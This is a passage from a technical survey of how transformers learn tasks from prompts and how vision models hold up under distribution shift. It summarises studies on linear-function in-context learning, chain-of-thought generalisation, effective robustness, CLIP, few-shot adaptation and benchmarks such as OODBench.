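where the model has to predict f(x_query). In the main experiment, each input is a list of 20 random numbers. The function f is linear, meaning that it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights stay the same within a prompt but differ between prompts, so the model has to work them out from the examples. With two numbers instead of 20, a prompt might give the output 3 for the input (1, 0) and −2 for (0, 1). The weights must then be 3 and −2, and the output for (2, 1) is 4.

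The natural comparison is least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function to data. Without noise, it finds all 20 weights exactly from 20 examples. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

The transformer can't have reached this accuracy by memorizing the training functions. Training covered about 32 million functions, and picking the best match among them for each new prompt would give an error of about 0.2. The transformer was also nearly as accurate when Garg and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 functions. It had therefore learned a procedure that works for linear functions in general.

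These test functions were new but came from the same distribution as the training functions. Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts in ways that training had not covered. Least squares would have no error in any row of this table.

| Change to the prompt | Transformer's error with 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All inputs confined to 10 of the 20 dimensions | 0.0006 |
| Examples share one pattern of plus and minus signs, and the query has another | 0.004 |
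| Weights three times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs twice as large | 0.043 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |
| Inputs a third as large | 0.30 |

In the test with different signs, the query lies far from every example, so a model that copied the output of the most similar example would do badly. The transformer also handled noisy outputs, although its training data had no noise. It tracked least squares except when the number of examples was close to 20. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, it matched least squares for the first 10 examples and then stopped improving.

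Changing the scale of the inputs hurt performance the most. Exact least squares works equally well at any scale, so the transformer had learned an approximation that works only for inputs close in scale to those it was trained on.

Garg and colleagues trained other transformers on more complicated functions. One learned small decision trees from 100 examples with an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program, but the transformer had the advantage of training on trees of exactly this type. Another, trained on small ReLU networks, could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. A ReLU network can represent any linear function, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so the linear functions were very unusual members of the family the transformer was trained on rather than a new family.

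### How many training tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many different tasks a transformer needs in training before it can learn new ones from a prompt. They trained each transformer on a fixed list of M linear functions of eight numbers, with some noise in the outputs, and compared its predictions with those of two rules.

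The list rule assumes that the prompt's function is one of the M in training. It averages their weights, giving function i a share proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of function i on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. No rule can do better on the training functions. Ridge regression, a variant of least squares that allows for noise, assumes instead that the weights could be anything from a bell-shaped distribution. For a function with a single weight, its estimate is

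Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose the training list contains only the weights 1 and 4, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt comes from a function with weight 2. If the only example has input 1 and output 2, the list rule gives weight 1 about 400 times the probability of weight 4, so its estimate is 1.01. Ridge regression gives 1.6. After four such examples, the list rule gives 1.00 and ridge regression 1.88. With more examples, ridge regression gets closer to the correct weight of 2, while the list rule puts even more probability on weight 1.

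Transformers trained on up to about 64 functions behaved like the list rule, doing well on those functions and badly on new ones. As the list grew, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, more training prompts per function made a transformer more specialised in its list. Above that threshold, they made it more like ridge regression and better at new functions.

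This result conflicts with the account of in-context learning as inference over pretraining tasks, at least if the prior contains only the tasks on the list. The transformers trained on long lists learned functions that have zero probability under such a prior. Their training loss therefore had to be above the minimum, which only the list rule achieves.

The threshold also grew slowly, roughly doubling each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of dimensions, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the range of possible functions grows exponentially with dimension. A smaller transformer reached its threshold at only 2,048 to 4,096 functions, perhaps because it had less capacity to store a list of them.

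The new functions in this experiment were similar to familiar ones because they came from the same bell-shaped distribution as those on the list, so the result does not show that a transformer can learn a different kind of function.

### Choosing between families of functions

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of different function types. In one mixture, half the prompts used linear functions of all 20 input numbers, and half used linear functions of only two. The transformer trained on this mixture did almost as well on each type as a transformer trained on that type alone. It evidently used the examples to identify the type of function in each prompt. A transformer trained only on functions of two numbers did badly on functions of all 20, although both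 types are linear.

They then tested combinations of straight lines and waves on a transformer that had trained on each separately. It could continue either one from a few examples. When the examples came from a weighted sum of the two, its predictions were reasonable only if one part dominated. If both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and often didn't fit the examples in the prompt.

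Rare functions caused similar failures. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and fewer than one in 10 million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The billion training examples still included about 100 such waves. The transformers did well on moderately unusual frequencies but failed on these extreme ones. A task can therefore occur in the training data and still be too rare for a model to learn it from a prompt.

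### Training on one part of the task space

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, withheld a whole region of tasks from training. Each task was a linear function of ten numbers, and its weights formed a vector of length 1, so every task corresponds to a point on a sphere. They chose one point as the pole, trained each transformer only on tasks within an angle φ of it, and tested it on tasks at every angle up to the opposite pole. Training covers half of the sphere at φ = 90° and all of it at φ = 180°. They trained 12 transformers, increasing φ in steps of 15°, and gave each one 50 examples per prompt.

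Transformers trained with φ below about 120° did well inside their training region and worse outside it. Those trained with φ of about 120° or more had low error in every direction, including those almost opposite the pole, so they had learned to handle tasks outside the support of their training distribution.

The best possible rule for the training region would fail this test, because it assumes that the answer lies inside the region. If training stops at 120° and the true direction is at 175°, the closest direction it can choose is 55° away. For standard random inputs, the average squared error is then

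2 − 2 cos 55° ≈ 0.85

The transformers beat such a rule far from the training region even when φ was as low as 45°, though they didn't yet perform equally well everywhere.

The share of the sphere that was new to the transformer depends on the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, a region with φ = 120° contains about 94% of all directions, because most directions lie near the equator, so the transformer had to generalise to only the remaining 6%. In three dimensions, the same angle covers 75% of the sphere, and Goddard and colleagues still found the transition near 120°. Every direction outside the region is the opposite of one inside it, so the new tasks were familiar ones with the sign reversed. That relationship alone was not enough for generalisation, since it also holds at 90°, where the transformers failed.

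The transition appeared in other settings too, but at different angles.

| Setting | Approximate φ at which the model generalised |
|---|---|
| Linear functions without noise | 120° |
| Linear functions with noise | 135° |
| Yes/no classification | 135° |
| Small ReLU networks, with all weights drawn from one sphere | 60° |
| Small ReLU networks, with each layer's weights drawn from its own sphere | 135° |
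| Linear functions, with the inputs restricted instead of the tasks | 105°, with a less clear transition |

The number of layers had no visible effect on the angle, but the number of training tasks did matter. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 transformers on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each, drawn from regions of different sizes. Transformers trained on few tasks learned only those tasks. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow region could learn new tasks from that region but not from elsewhere. Transformers needed many tasks from a wide region to generalise everywhere.

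When a prompt contained only a few examples, specialised transformers beat least squares on tasks from the region they were trained on, because training had already ruled out most directions. A developer who expects only familiar tasks may prefer a specialised model.

Goddard and colleagues cite another experiment in which transformers failed on test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. This result resembles Xu and colleagues' finding that a ReLU network extrapolates a linear function only if its training inputs cover every direction. In both cases, how widely the training data ranged mattered less than whether it missed any direction entirely.

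### Common and rare tasks in pretraining

Developers can't cover every task equally, so they have to decide how much of the training data to devote to unusual ones. Azizian and Hasan (2026) analysed this choice in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, first posted in October 2025. They compared light-tailed distributions, such as the bell curve, where extreme tasks almost never appear, with heavy-tailed ones, where they appear occasionally.

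They separate two sources of error. One is failing to identify the right task from the prompt. For an ideal learner, they prove that this error is at most about

(C / T) × log(1 / π(θ))

where T is the number of examples, C is a constant, and π(θ) is how densely the pretraining distribution covered the task θ. There is also a smaller term that barely depends on that distribution. If the density falls off as exp(−θ²), a task at θ = 10 has log(1/π) = 100, ignoring constants. If it falls off as 1/θ⁴, the figure is 4 × log 10, or 9.2. The heavy-tailed distribution would then need roughly a tenth as many examples for the same bound.

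The other source is imperfect learning from a limited number of pretraining tasks. Heavy tails make this worse, because a small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution is less likely to represent the whole accurately. Azizian and Hasan's experiments with linear functions showed both effects. With unlimited pretraining tasks, transformers trained on the bell curve did best on tasks near its centre, and those trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best on tasks far from it. With few pretraining tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

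The researchers also varied how strongly each value in a sequence depended on earlier ones. Cutting the number of pretraining tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when this dependence was strong, but barely changed the error when the dependence was weak. This may matter for language, where a word can depend on text much earlier in a document, but they tested only numerical sequences.

The proof about identifying tasks assumes that a trained transformer matches the best possible predictor for its pretraining distribution. Goddard and colleagues' transformers did better than that predictor on tasks outside their training region. The bound may therefore understate how well transformers do on tasks that pretraining left out, since π(θ) is zero for those tasks and the bound gives no limit on the error.

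### Step-by-step reasoning on new problems

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. A model that can carry out each step might solve a new problem by combining familiar steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* with two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write down the result of each.

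| Test problems | Small model trained from scratch | LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01% | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One familiar and one new operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New operations only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures give the share of responses that were correct in full, so they don't show which part of a response was wrong. In one test, the small model had trained on every pair of operations except moving a letter twice. It got the first move right every time but almost always gave the wrong final answer, apparently because it continued with a pair from training. In another test, the model had trained on replacing letters and then moving one, and was asked to do these in the reverse order. It always gave the right answer after a wrong intermediate step. The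 order of these operations makes no difference to the final string, so the model could reach the right answer by following the order from training. When Zhao and colleagues used operations whose order does matter, the model failed completely.

Changes of length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings failed on every string of two, three, five or six letters. The larger models, fine-tuned on two-step problems, scored 0% on one-step problems and at most 0.26% on three-step ones. A model that could carry out each operation separately should do better on one-step problems than on two-step ones, so fine-tuning had probably taught these models a fixed two-step pattern.

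Zhao and colleagues tested changes of format by inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the prompt. Accuracy in the larger models fell from 100% to nearly zero as the share of altered text rose to 30%. Changes to the string or to the named operations lowered accuracy the most. These results are weaker evidence about reasoning, because such changes can remove information the model needs to find the answer.

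Goedecke, a critic of the paper, pointed out that its model had only about 600,000 parameters (weights). LLaMA3-8B has more than 10,000 times as many, and the smaller model may lack abilities that larger ones have. The revised paper partly answers this objection by reporting the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and in the two larger fine-tuned models. Zhao and colleagues ran these additional tests themselves, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment on larger models.

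Lack of variety in the training tasks may be a bigger problem with the experiment than size. Two operations allow only four ordered pairs, and the models trained on at most three of them. Raventós and colleagues' transformers needed thousands of tasks before they stopped relying on a list of training tasks, so a model trained on three pairs may fail because it saw too few. The fine-tuned models had broad pretraining, but narrow fine-tuning can override it, as when Qwen models stopped following language tags after training on English answers. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how a large model reasons without such fine-tuning.

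Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error that, like Ben-David and colleagues' bound, grows with the difference between the training and test distributions. When the distributions don't overlap, the bound is at least twice the largest possible loss. Every possible error satisfies it, so it doesn't imply that reasoning will fail on new problems.

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data in which only 0.015% of the examples were the new kind of problem, it quickly learned to solve other problems of that kind. Training on strings of varied length also improved its accuracy on new lengths.

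### When familiar steps combine

In other experiments, models combined steps successfully. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) studies models that learn single steps and then have to chain them. For example, a model that has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German could translate from English to German by way of French. The paper proves that the error on the whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the individual steps, and that the constant doesn't depend on the number of steps.

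In the simplest version of this argument, a model that errs on 1% of cases at each of 20 steps gets at most 20% of the chains wrong. This bound is the sum of the error rates at each step, so a long chain needs very reliable steps. If the steps the model faces in use differ from those in training, the bound has an extra term for each step.

The proof also requires each written step to contain everything the model needs for the next one. In experiments on symbolic puzzles and school mathematics, Liang and colleagues found that models could solve longer problems than those in training, and that writing down the current state of the problem was crucial. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports a similar result for a transformer trained with reinforcement learning. The transformer trained on problems that needed at most four steps and generalised to problems that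 needed up to 11.

These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' if a "step" includes its context. Their model had been trained to move a letter, but never as the second move in a row, so the second step was unfamiliar. Liang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every step is familiar. The transformer in the reinforcement learning experiment had been trained on problems of several lengths, which may have helped it learn a step that it could repeat.

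A model can therefore use examples in a prompt to do more than retrieve a task from pretraining. It can select a family of functions, fit a new member of it, and sometimes extend it to a region left out of training. It can also chain familiar steps into a longer solution. But a model can't always combine the parts it has learned; for example, transformers that had learned lines and waves could not add the two together.

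How far such combinations can reach in a large language model is still unknown. Goddard and colleagues measured the distance between a new task and the training tasks as an angle, but nobody has an equivalent measure for tasks described in ordinary language.

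## Benchmarks that measure accuracy under distribution shift

Researchers who build shift benchmarks use two test sets, one that matches a model's training data and one that differs from it in a known way. They use the drop in accuracy between the two to estimate how much the change harms the model's performance, so they don't have to measure how far each input lies from the training data.

### How researchers build a shifted test set

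Most image benchmarks of this kind start from the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They keep the class names and change the pictures, so they test how models handle covariate shift rather than new classes.

| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes |
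| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified |
| ObjectNet | Everyday objects in unusual positions and settings |

A low score on ImageNet-A partly reflects how its makers chose the photographs. They kept only those that one network misclassified, so this network scores close to zero, and similar networks tend to do badly too.

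WILDS, a collection of ten datasets from 2021, takes its shifts from practical applications. In one dataset, a model learns to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals and is tested on slides from a new one. Standard training gave 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches of the slides used for training and 70.3% on slides from the new hospital. The new hospital's slides may also be harder to classify, which would lower accuracy even without a shift. If a second model trained on slides from the new hospital does well there, most of the drop comes from the shift.

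### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on the original test set are usually more accurate on the shifted one too. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of studies that plotted one accuracy against the other and found that ordinary image classifiers lie close to a straight line. People are about equally accurate on both test sets, whereas the classifiers' line generally runs below the line of equal accuracy and parallel to it.

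This regularity makes a raw score under shift hard to interpret. If a new training method raises accuracy on sketches by 5 points, it may simply have produced a better classifier overall. Effective robustness is the accuracy that remains after allowing for this:

ρ(f) = A_shift(f) − β(A_in(f))

Here A_in(f) is model f's accuracy on the original test set, A_shift(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the line fitted to standard models. Suppose two standard models score 70% and 80% on the original test set, and 58% and 69% respectively on the shifted one. The line through these points is β(a) = 1.1a − 19, with accuracies in per cent.

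| Model | Original test | Shifted test | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 85% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 0 |
| Q | 75% | 70% | 63.5% | 6.5 points |

Q has the higher effective robustness, but P is still the better choice for classifying the shifted pictures. Effective robustness is useful for finding training methods that do more than raise accuracy in general.

The line describes a trend across models of very different accuracy, and individual models can depart from it. For example, D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied widely. The line can also change with the training data, so Feuer and colleagues mainly report the plain average of accuracy over several shifted test sets.

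### CLIP's scores in 2021

The 2021 paper that introduced CLIP reported a large departure from the line. It compared the best zero-shot CLIP model with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet that had the same accuracy as CLIP on ImageNet itself.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
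| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Because the two models have the same ImageNet accuracy, β predicts the same score for both, so each difference in the table is also a difference in effective robustness. The difference on ImageNet-A is inflated because its makers selected pictures that a model closely related to ResNet-101 got wrong. This selection doesn't explain the differences on renditions, sketches and ObjectNet.

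But the comparison treats ImageNet as the in-distribution test for both models, which is correct for ResNet-101, but CLIP was trained on captioned pictures from the web. If those included many drawings, sketches may have been about as familiar to CLIP as ImageNet's photographs. In that case, a line fitted to networks trained on ImageNet would be a poor guide to CLIP's expected score. The two models also differ in size, design and training method, so the table can't show which difference mattered. Later work suggests it was the variety of CLIP's training images.

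### Tests that found no general advantage from language

One early explanation was that captions had taught CLIP more general visual features. Devillers, Choksi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does language help generalization in vision models?* without using CLIP's text encoder. They classified images with prototypes made from one, five or ten labelled examples per class. The six datasets covered digits, clothing, birds and everyday objects.

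CLIP and three other models trained with language did no better than networks trained on images alone. BiT-M, which was trained on 14 million labelled pictures without captions, did best overall. The ranking was similar when the researchers grouped unlabelled pictures into clusters or trained a linear classifier on the features. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels also fooled CLIP more easily than they fooled the image-only networks.

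These results are compatible with CLIP's scores on sketches, because Devillers and colleagues tested a smaller version of CLIP on six datasets, none of which was a shifted version of ImageNet. They also removed the text encoder, which CLIP needs for zero-shot classification. BiT-M had an advantage on birds because its training labels included the species in the test. The tests are still evidence against the broader claim that learning from language improves visual features for every purpose.

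Feuer and colleagues compared the accuracy under distribution shift of models trained with class labels and models trained with captions. They trained more than 25 models on pictures that had both, so they could compare the two kinds of training on the same data. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary labels on 2.4 million pictures had about the same accuracy and robustness as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. Among accurate models trained on equivalent data, those trained with captions were less robust.

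This result covers only 100 classes, and the tests on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A used just 35 of them. The ResNet-50 can recognise only those 100 classes, while a CLIP user can supply any class name. Feuer and colleagues also cite a study that found that language helped when the pretraining set was large and the captions were descriptive. But a model doesn't need language to be robust on a fixed list of classes.

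### Why fine-tuning can reduce accuracy under shift

When CLIP's developers trained a linear classifier on its image features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. The 9.2-point gain came from learning something specific to ImageNet's photographs.

Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, can do more damage. A model with three weights illustrates one cause. Suppose it computes a feature from a daylight signal and an infrared signal, then multiplies the feature by a classifier weight w:

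output = w × (a × daylight + b × infrared)

Pretraining has set a = b = 1, so the feature responds equally to both signals. The new classifier starts at w = 0, and the correct output for a signal of strength 1 is 1. All the fine-tuning pictures are in daylight, so the infrared signal is always zero.

Gradient descent with small steps changes w and a together until w × a = 1, at about w = 0.79 and a = 1.27. It doesn't change b, which has no effect on the training loss. The model now gives the right output for daylight, but it outputs 0.79 for an infrared signal of strength 1, because fine-tuning fitted the classifier to the changed daylight feature and left the infrared feature as it was.

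Linear probing trains the classifier while keeping the features fixed. In this example it sets w = 1, which is right for both signals. If the developer then unfreezes the other weights, they don't change, because the error is already zero. In a real network some error remains, so the features still change, but usually less than they would if training started from a random classifier.

Kumar and colleagues analysed this effect in 2022 and tested it on ten datasets. Full fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate than linear probing on familiar data but 7 points less accurate under shift. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points under shift.

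Another remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after

Suppose the original model favours the right class by 2 on a sketch but favours a wrong class by 1 on a photograph. The fine-tuned model favours a wrong class by 1 on the sketch but the right class by 3 on the photograph. If the scores change roughly linearly between the two sets of weights, the model halfway between them favours the right class by about 0.5 on the sketch and 1 on the photograph, so it classifies both correctly.

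Wortsman and colleagues introduced this method for CLIP in 2021. They reported gains of 4 to 6 points over earlier methods on shifted versions of ImageNet, and a gain of 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. Feuer and colleagues note that such methods had still not reproduced the robustness of zero-shot CLIP.

### Adapting CLIP with a few examples

With only a few labelled pictures, developers usually leave most of CLIP's weights alone. Mohammad, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Only Heterogeneous Image-Patch-Text Graph Supervision for Advancing Few-Shot Learning Adapters*, freeze them all. Their method, TOGA, adds a second term to CLIP's score for each class:

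final score = zero-shot score + α × similarity to the labelled pictures of that class

During training, a larger network that examines patches of each picture helps to tune the similarity term. The developers discard this network afterwards. *SD-LoRA* (Mohammad, Behera and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, also adjusts the image encoder. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix, which leaves far fewer numbers to train. For a 768 by 768 matrix, two thin matrices of width 4 contain 6,144 numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix.

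The table compares these methods with two older ones that learn their prompts as vectors of numbers. CoOp learns prompts for the text encoder only, and MaPLe learns them for both the text and image encoders. All four adapt a mid-sized CLIP model to ordinary ImageNet photographs, then classify the shifted pictures without further training.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | MaPLe | TOGA | SD-LoRA |
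|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 71.5% | 70.7% | 72.3% | 74.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.8% | 64.2% | 64.1% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 75.2% | 77.0% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.2% | 48.0% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| **Average of all five** | 59.1% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| **Average of the four shifted sets** | 57.2% | 59.3% | 60.3% | 60.8% | 60.5% |

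TOGA, published in March 2026, raised the five-set average from 59.1% to 63.1%. SD-LoRA reached 63.3% in November, but its lead comes from ImageNet itself, and TOGA is still slightly ahead on the four shifted sets. The gains were largest on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, the shifted set most similar to it. On ImageNet-A, both methods gained only about 2 points, less than MaPLe did. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that models misclassify ImageNet-A photographs because of unusual poses and surroundings, a problem that better use of local detail may not fix.

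The TOGA paper concludes that few-shot adaptation did not erode CLIP's robustness. Accuracy rose on every test set, but effective robustness probably fell. If the trend line has a slope of 1, TOGA's gain of 5.6 points on ImageNet should come with an equal gain under shift. The actual gain under shift was 3.6 points, so effective robustness fell by 2 points. On the same assumption, it fell by about 4 points for SD-LoRA.

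TOGA used 16 labelled pictures per class, or 16,000 in all, but these were ordinary ImageNet photographs, which gave the model little information about sketches. Examples from the unfamiliar domain can help much more. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, SD-LoRA reached 76.8% accuracy with one labelled image per class and 94.0% with 16.

Adaptation can also reduce accuracy on classes with no training examples. In tests on 11 datasets, CoOp raised accuracy on the classes it was trained on from 69.3% to 82.7%, but lowered it on other classes from 74.2% to 63.2%. SD-LoRA improved both, to 87.2% and 86.6%, so this trade-off depends on the method.

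The standard tests also use the same number of labelled examples for every class. With ten classes and 16 shots, that means 160 pictures, 16 per class, whereas a real collection might have 100 pictures of one class and one of another. Baklouti, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *PRiSM*, built a benchmark with unequal classes, whose proportions can differ between the labelled examples and the test. The accuracy of leading methods dropped substantially, and the drop was larger with more labelled pictures. They add that many methods need a separate labelled set for choosing their settings, so these methods may use more labelled examples than the number of shots suggests.

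### Few-shot learning in a different domain

In cross-domain few-shot benchmarks, a model trains on one dataset and then receives a small support set from another, with different classes and a different kind of image. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Karania and Maul, 2026) used one frozen image encoder throughout and assigned each image to the nearest of five prototypes, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

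| Pictures | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | 62.1% | 82.8% |
| Skin lesions | 28.4% | 38.9% |

With five examples per class, the same encoder reached 98.3% accuracy on miniImageNet, about 59 points higher than on skin lesions. Karania and Maul also tried a network that adjusts the prototypes to each new picture. It changed average accuracy by −0.7 to +2.1 points, far less than the differences between domains.

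Distribution shift may not explain the whole drop in accuracy from miniImageNet to skin lesions, because lesions may be hard to tell apart even for a model trained on them. The miniImageNet score may also overstate how well the model learns new classes. Its encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, the source of miniImageNet, so Karania and Maul warn that it may already have seen the held-out classes.

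Galan-Cuenca and colleagues separated the effect of the domain more directly in September 2026 by keeping the target task fixed and changing only the pretraining. Averaged over their eight target datasets, pretraining in the target's own domain raised accuracy by 33.41 percentage points compared with training on the support set alone. Pretraining in a different domain raised it by 23.75 points, about 71% as much. Standard benchmarks therefore overstate the accuracy of these methods by 9.66 points, at least for users who have no large labelled collection from their own domain. Pretraining in the target's domain added about 37 to 46 points for handwriting, historical symbols and music notation, but only 13.4 points for CIFAR-FS and 10.0 for miniImageNet, the two sets of ordinary photographs.

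The exact size of the gap depends on the averaging method. In an appendix, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues average over every source-target pair instead of over targets, and the benefit of pretraining elsewhere falls to 20.35 points.

Accuracy on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, depends heavily on the dataset used for pretraining. With one example each of five new characters, pretraining on other Omniglot characters gave 62.3% accuracy. Pretraining on the seven other datasets averaged 43.4%, and the worst of them was 27 points below the Omniglot figure. With five examples each of 20 characters, the averages were closer, at 61.7% and 53.8%. But accuracy with the other datasets ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%, so the best of them beat pretraining on Omniglot itself, perhaps because it has more pictures per class than Omniglot, which has only 20.

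Fine-tuning on the support set recovered part of the accuracy lost to the change of domain. It added an average of 7.69 points after pretraining in a different domain and 1.37 points after pretraining in the target domain. Applied to the main averages, these gains would shrink the gap from 9.66 points to about 3.3.

The source pictures didn't need labels. In one version, the researchers treated each unlabelled picture as its own class and used cropped, rotated or blurred copies as its support set. The network had to match the original picture to its altered copies. After fine-tuning on the target's support set, this method gained 27.71 points over no pretraining, compared with 27.97 for pretraining with labels. Another version, which grouped similar pictures into artificial classes, gained 24.98 points.

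Across the methods that pretrain on a different dataset, the best source dataset beat the worst by 11.2 points on average after fine-tuning. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues combined several measures of similarity between datasets into one score and used it to pick a source in advance. Measured before fine-tuning, the median choice was only 1.37 points worse than the best available source. However, they appear to have developed the score on the same eight datasets, so it may do worse on a new one.

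Galan-Cuenca and colleagues' absolute scores are low by the standards of the field. In 2016, Vinyals and colleagues' matching network reached 93.8% on a harder Omniglot test, with 20 characters and one example of each. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues shrank every picture to 40 by 40 pixels, gave all networks the same short pretraining and averaged over three methods. These choices make the comparison between sources fair, but the gap could be larger or smaller for a large modern encoder.

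### OODBench

Newer benchmarks test models that answer questions about pictures. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, February 2026) contains about 40,000 yes-or-no items built from existing collections of everyday and street scenes. Each item pairs a picture with an object in it. The model must answer both whether the object is present and whether it is absent, so always answering "yes" does not help.

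The objects belong to common classes such as cars and people. Lin and colleagues looked for cases where the object is inconspicuous, unrelated to the main subject or unusual in form. To find them, they used CLIP and BLIP-2, which both score how well a picture and a text match. Each model flagged an item if it scored the correct object below 0.05 or below a wrong one. Items flagged by one model form the simple set, and those flagged by both form the hard set. People then checked a sample.

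| Model | Not flagged | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Most errors on the hard set were failures to detect objects that were present. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's accuracy on the hard set rose from 63.5% to 73.5%, but GPT-4o's accuracy on the unflagged items fell from 92.0% to 78.1%. Counting was harder still: GPT-4o was right on 48.3% of the unflagged items and 36.0% of the hard ones.

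Lin and colleagues selected the items in a way that makes a drop in accuracy more likely, as with ImageNet-A. An object that two models barely detect is often small, hidden or ambiguous, and may be hard for any model, whatever its training data. Some of the tested models also use CLIP's image encoder and may share its weaknesses. Replacing the two scoring models with others changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, but the replacements also score how well pictures match texts. Changing the number of scoring models had a larger effect. Accuracy was highest with one, fell with two (the number the benchmark uses) and partly recovered with three for most of the tested models.

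The ten tested models date mostly from 2024, so their scores don't describe current systems.

### When the training data are unknown

Lin and colleagues also had to show that their items were out-of-distribution. For models with open training data, they estimated that very little of the data resembled the flagged items. They couldn't do this for GPT-4o or Gemini, so they took those models' drop in accuracy as evidence that the items were out-of-distribution for them. That reasoning is circular if the benchmark is meant to test whether accuracy drops on out-of-distribution items. Accuracy would also drop on pictures that were familiar but hard.

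A high score is just as difficult to interpret. Suppose two models each classify 60% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, but one trained on no sketches and the other on a million. The first has learned about shapes from photographs well enough to recognise them in a new style, and might also recognise them in infrared pictures. The second may have learned only what sketches look like. If their ImageNet scores also match, their effective robustness is the same. To tell the models apart, a researcher would need access to the training pictures, or a version of the second model trained without the sketches.

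## Searches of the training data, and retraining with parts removed

Some large collections of captioned pictures are public, and so are models trained on them, so researchers can check whether a zero-shot success involves anything new to the model. They can count how often each concept in a test occurs in the training data and compare the counts with the model's accuracy. They can also delete a concept or a style of picture from the data, train a new model on the rest and measure how far its accuracy falls.

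A search can cover thousands of concepts with little computation, but it only finds correlations. If a model recognises zebras and fails on a rare sparrow, the cause may be that the data contain few pictures of the sparrow, or that it looks like many other sparrows. Retraining with some data removed can separate these causes because it changes the training data and keeps the test pictures the same. It takes far more computation, and it works only if the deletion is thorough. A smaller training set can also lower accuracy by itself, so the best comparison is with a model trained on an equally large set that still contains the deleted material.

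### Counting class names in captions

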